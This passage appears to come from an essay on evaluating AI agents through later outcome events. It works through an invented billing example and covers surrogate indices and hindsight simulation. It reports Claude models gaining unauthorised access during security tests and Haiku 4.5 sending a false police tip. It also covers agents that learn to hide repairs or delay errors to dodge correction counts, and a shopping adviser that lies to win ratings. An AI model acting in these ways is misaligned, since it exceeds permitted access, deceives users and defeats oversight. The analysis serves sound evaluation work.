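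The mix of tasks varies even for a single agent. Features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of the commits it made directly, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the direct commits. Comparing authors within the same project, as the better studies do, doesn't remove these differences. Researchers would also need to compare tasks of the same type and similar difficulty, or randomly assign each task to an agent or a person.

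## Setting up delayed checks on AI agents' work

The software studies relied on histories that version-control systems store automatically. Most other work by AI agents leaves no such history, so an organisation that wants to learn from later failures has to set up its records before the work begins. The medical look-forward design is a good starting point. For example, a company's AI agent might enter new customers' contracts into a billing system. If the agent enters a price or discount wrongly, the customer gets a wrong bill, which the company may have to correct later.

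### Deciding what to count before the work begins

For each delivery, the company first needs to record the task, who accepted the delivery and when, the agent's instructions, and the exact version of the model that did the work. It should also keep a copy of the work as delivered. The model version matters because old models stay in use alongside new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) introduced Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, in October 2025, and the company was still running it nine months later.

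Next, the company pairs the task with a later event, much as SPADE pairs dizziness with stroke. An error in the task must be able to cause the event, and the event must be unlikely if the work was sound. For contract entry, a correction to the price on a bill is a good choice, but late payment is a poor one because most customers who pay late do so for reasons unrelated to how the contract was entered. The company should write down the pair before it has any results, or someone could try dozens of events until one made the agent look good.

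A negative control is useful here too. Suppose sales staff, not the agent, enter customers' addresses. If address corrections are also more common in the agent's contracts than in the comparison group, the two groups probably differ in some way unrelated to the agent.

The observation window depends on how soon anyone uses the work. This company bills monthly, so 90 days covers about three bills. If some contracts start weeks after the agent enters them, the window should start at the first bill, since customers can't notice a wrong price before then.

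The comparison group should show how many corrections would happen if nobody had missed an error. The company can pick some of the agent's contracts at random and have an experienced employee check them against the signed paperwork before accepting them. Later corrections to these contracts will mostly have other causes, such as a customer renegotiating the price. Giving a random share of contracts to people instead would show only whether the agent does better or worse than they do. If the company can't choose at random, it should at least match contracts by type, size and month.

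Finally, a reviewer gets every contract that had a correction, mixed with a random sample of contracts that had none. As in the two-step chart review, the reviewer first judges the work without knowing what happened later.

### An example with 10,000 tasks

Suppose the company accepts 10,000 contracts in the ordinary way and another 2,500 after the extra check. All the numbers in the table are invented.

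| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 120 corrections ÷ 10,000 contracts | 120 per 10,000 |
| Base rate | 15 corrections ÷ 2,500 checked contracts | 60 per 10,000 |
| Excess rate | 120 − 60 | 60 per 10,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 54 errors confirmed ÷ 120 contracts reviewed | 45% |
| Error rate in contracts with no correction | 8 errors ÷ 400 contracts sampled | 2.0% |
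| Estimated errors that led to no correction | 2.0% × 9,880 contracts | About 198 |

The 95% confidence interval for the excess rate is roughly 23 to 97 per 10,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small comparison group, and doubling that group to 5,000 would reduce the margin of error from 37 to 30 per 10,000. A team with only 400 contracts would expect about five corrections, which is too few to judge an agent by, just as most hospitals see too few strokes to be judged by them.

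The reviewers confirmed 54 errors, close to the 60 excess corrections. If they had confirmed 110, they might have been blaming the agent for corrections with other causes, or the extra check might have missed many errors, making the base rate too high.

The company found only about a fifth of the agent's errors through corrections. Counting only those errors gives an error rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is probably nearer 2.5%. The sample of 400 is small, so the number of errors without a correction could be from about 100 to 385.

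### Why later months may be a poor baseline

The Johns Hopkins measure can take its base rate from later months because the risk after a missed stroke soon levels off. But a wrong entry in a contract does no harm until a bill or a renewal uses it, which may be months later.

Suppose unrelated corrections run at 20 a month per 10,000 contracts, and the agent's errors cause another 20 a month throughout the first year. The company would see 40 corrections every month that year. Subtracting the later rate from the early one would give an excess of zero, even though the agent's errors caused half of the corrections. If many of the errors were in discounts that begin after a year, the result could be negative.

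A matched group is safer because the company compares both groups over the same 90 days and doesn't have to assume that the risk levels off. The comparison still misses faults that surface later. To find out how many there are, the company could follow some contracts from both groups for two years.

### Results that arrive after the model has changed

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. With a 90-day window, only work that Fable 5 delivered in its first 63 days would have had complete results by then, and with a 180-day window, none of its work would.

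Finding an error can take even longer than the window. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it because the search left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August.

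Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could search so widely only because it had kept the transcripts.

Late results are still useful. The billing company has to correct faulty contracts whichever model entered them. It can also test the new model on the 54 tasks with confirmed errors, which takes hours instead of months. It should rerun the old model on them too, because an agent's output varies and the old model would probably get some right the second time. If the new model does much better, it has probably overcome some of the old model's weaknesses, though it may have new ones that these tasks don't test.

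### Repairs that nobody records

Suppose the company adds a second agent that looks for inconsistent prices and fixes them before customers get their bills. If this agent catches half of the errors that would have led to corrections, the excess rate falls from 60 to 30 per 10,000, even though the first agent makes as many errors as before. Customers benefit, but the company might wrongly conclude that the first agent has improved.

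Version control would record a repair like this, but a spreadsheet or billing system may keep only the latest entry.

The company can require every agent to log what it changes and why. It can also compare the copy of each contract saved at delivery with the version in use 90 days later. Any unexplained difference counts as an outcome event and goes to a reviewer.

### A false tip that caused no event

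On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

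The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police only then learned of the tip, found it in the website's records, and called the two-month delay unacceptable.

Counting later events would not have revealed this error, because no detective followed up the tip and nobody complained. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it had found of this and similar behaviour had minimal real-world impact. That was partly luck in this case, since investigators might have spent time on the tip if it hadn't gone to spam.

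Random sampling is also unlikely to find a one-off error. If one task in 10,000 contains such an error, a sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including it. It is better to use a trigger based on what the agent does than one based on what happens afterwards. A rule that flagged every form sent to an outside website could have alerted someone to the tip the same day.

### Training an agent on its own outcomes

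If a developer trains an agent by rewarding it when its work needs fewer later corrections, the agent may learn to reduce corrections without making fewer errors. It could repair faults without logging them, favour mistakes that surface after day 90, or word its messages so that customers are less likely to question a bill. It wouldn't need to intend any of this, because training reinforces whatever lowers the number of corrections.

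Online platforms have a similar problem when they rely on early signs of long-term success. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant described how past experiments might show that people who are active on day 7 are also more likely to be active on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, the notifications will raise activity on day 7, but that activity may no longer predict activity on day 60.

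In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed the same problem in language models. They trained a shopping adviser to earn good ratings from simulated users at the end of each conversation. The ratings rose steadily, but the real value of the advice fell until users would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the model said that two products had the 8K screen the customer wanted, when neither did.

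To check whether training has reduced errors, the billing company can keep at least one measure out of training, such as the error rate in its random sample. Suppose training cuts corrections from 120 to 70 per 10,000, so the excess falls from 60 to 10. If the agent has improved that much, the error rate in contracts without a correction should fall by a similar proportion, from 2% to about 0.3%. If that rate is still 2%, the agent has probably learned to avoid corrections without making fewer errors.

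### Feedback after simulated consequences

Waiting for real consequences would make training very slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them, using a method called hindsight simulation. After a simulated user acted on the model's advice, another language model predicted what would happen next, such as whether a product met the user's needs. A language model evaluator then rated the advice in light of this outcome.

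Misleading advice can make someone expect a good outcome, but it can't change the simulated outcome if the simulation doesn't depend on the advice being true. The simulation will sometimes be wrong, but the adviser can't get a better rating by distorting it.

Liang and colleagues tested the result on 200 people, who chose products after talking to one of two versions of a small language model. True utility, their measure of real benefit, was −1 if someone bought a product that didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price of the one chosen, so the maximum was 1.

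| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating once buyers knew whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they could not have been used to tell which model gave better advice. But the task was unusually simple, because a product either had the required feature or didn't. Good advice can also turn out badly by chance, and an evaluator who knows the outcome may then rate the advice lower, as doctors do when they review charts. Averaging over many simulated outcomes should reduce this problem.

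Similarly, before accepting a contract, the billing company could simulate two years of bills, including a renewal, and check whether the prices and discounts match the signed paperwork. This would reveal a wrong second-year discount in minutes, but not a fault that depends on something the simulation leaves out, such as a future change in tax rules.

### Predicting late failures from early signs

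Another way to shorten the wait is to use early results to predict late ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signs into a single prediction of the late outcome. They first use older data, which include both the early signs and the late outcome, to learn how the two are related. They then apply that relationship to a new experiment in which only the early signs are available:

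Surrogate index = expected late outcome, given the early signs and what was known beforehand

Estimated effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

Suppose that, in the billing company's older data, 10% of contracts that staff edited within a week of delivery needed a correction within a year, compared with 2% of the rest. The company randomly divides new contracts between its current agent and a new one. Staff edit 10% of the current agent's contracts in the first week and 5% of the new agent's.

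| Agent | Calculation | Predicted share needing a correction within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 10% × 10% + 90% × 2% | 2.8% |
| New | 5% × 10% + 95% × 2% | 2.4% |

After a week, the company can estimate that the new agent will cause 40 fewer corrections per 10,000 contracts over the year.

This estimate depends on three assumptions. The two groups of contracts must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The link between early edits and later corrections must be the same as in the older data. The most important, called surrogacy, is that the choice of agent affects later corrections only through early edits. Once we know whether staff edited a contract, knowing which agent entered it must not help predict a correction.

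A new model could easily break that last assumption. If it writes neater contracts, staff may edit fewer of them even though wrong discounts are just as common, and the predicted improvement would then be false. The company can't test surrogacy with this data until the late results arrive.

Hidden differences between contracts in the older data can also mislead the company. Complicated contracts may need both more early edits and more later corrections, even if the edits don't reflect errors by the agent. If the records don't show which contracts were complicated, the company may overestimate the benefit of fewer edits. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method that addresses such hidden differences.

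Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them from the other three sites' data. Six quarters of early results were enough to closely estimate the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a surrogate index gave nearly the same estimates after the first month as actual revenue did after 18 months. Using early revenue directly to decide whom to target did not clearly improve on the existing approach.

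The experts whose views Sigerson and colleagues collected were more cautious about complex indices. They said that measuring the outcome of interest early was often hard to improve on. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. But the experts thought this approach could work poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-off event or when a product changes radically. Both conditions could apply to a new model that makes occasional billing errors, so the company has good reason to combine several early signs.

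Early results can also be the opposite of later ones. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. The billing company could use early signs to decide whether to try a new agent more widely, while following a random share of its contracts for the full year.

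### Work with no usable later event

Some work is hard to judge by later events because its errors may never surface or because the outcome depends on many other things. The table gives examples.

| Work | Possible later event | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract entry | A correction to a bill | Some customers never notice a wrong price |
| Answers to customers | The same customer asks about the same problem again | Some customers give up or go elsewhere |
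| Forecasts | The predicted event happens or doesn't | One wrong forecast may still have been reasonable |
| Research summaries | Someone finds a wrong fact | Most readers don't check the sources |
| Advice on a major decision | The decision turns out badly | Nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out |

Forecasts are the easiest of the last three to judge, because an agent can make hundreds of them. If events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, its probabilities are reliable on average, even though many individual forecasts will be wrong.

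A research summary may contain a false claim that nobody ever uses. If somebody does use it, the decision they base on it may still turn out well, or fail for another reason. A widely read summary is also more likely to receive corrections, so it could look worse than a poorer one that few people open.

Advice has a similar problem. A company that follows an agent's advice to enter a new market may lose money because of a recession, and it can't find out what would have happened if it had stayed out. Comparing many similar decisions, with the advice assigned at random, could show whether the advice helps on average, but few organisations make enough similar decisions to do this.

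For research and one-off advice, it is usually better to check a random sample of the work directly. A reviewer can compare each important claim with its source and repeat the calculations. A second person can also answer the same question without seeing the agent's work, which may reveal evidence the agent left out.
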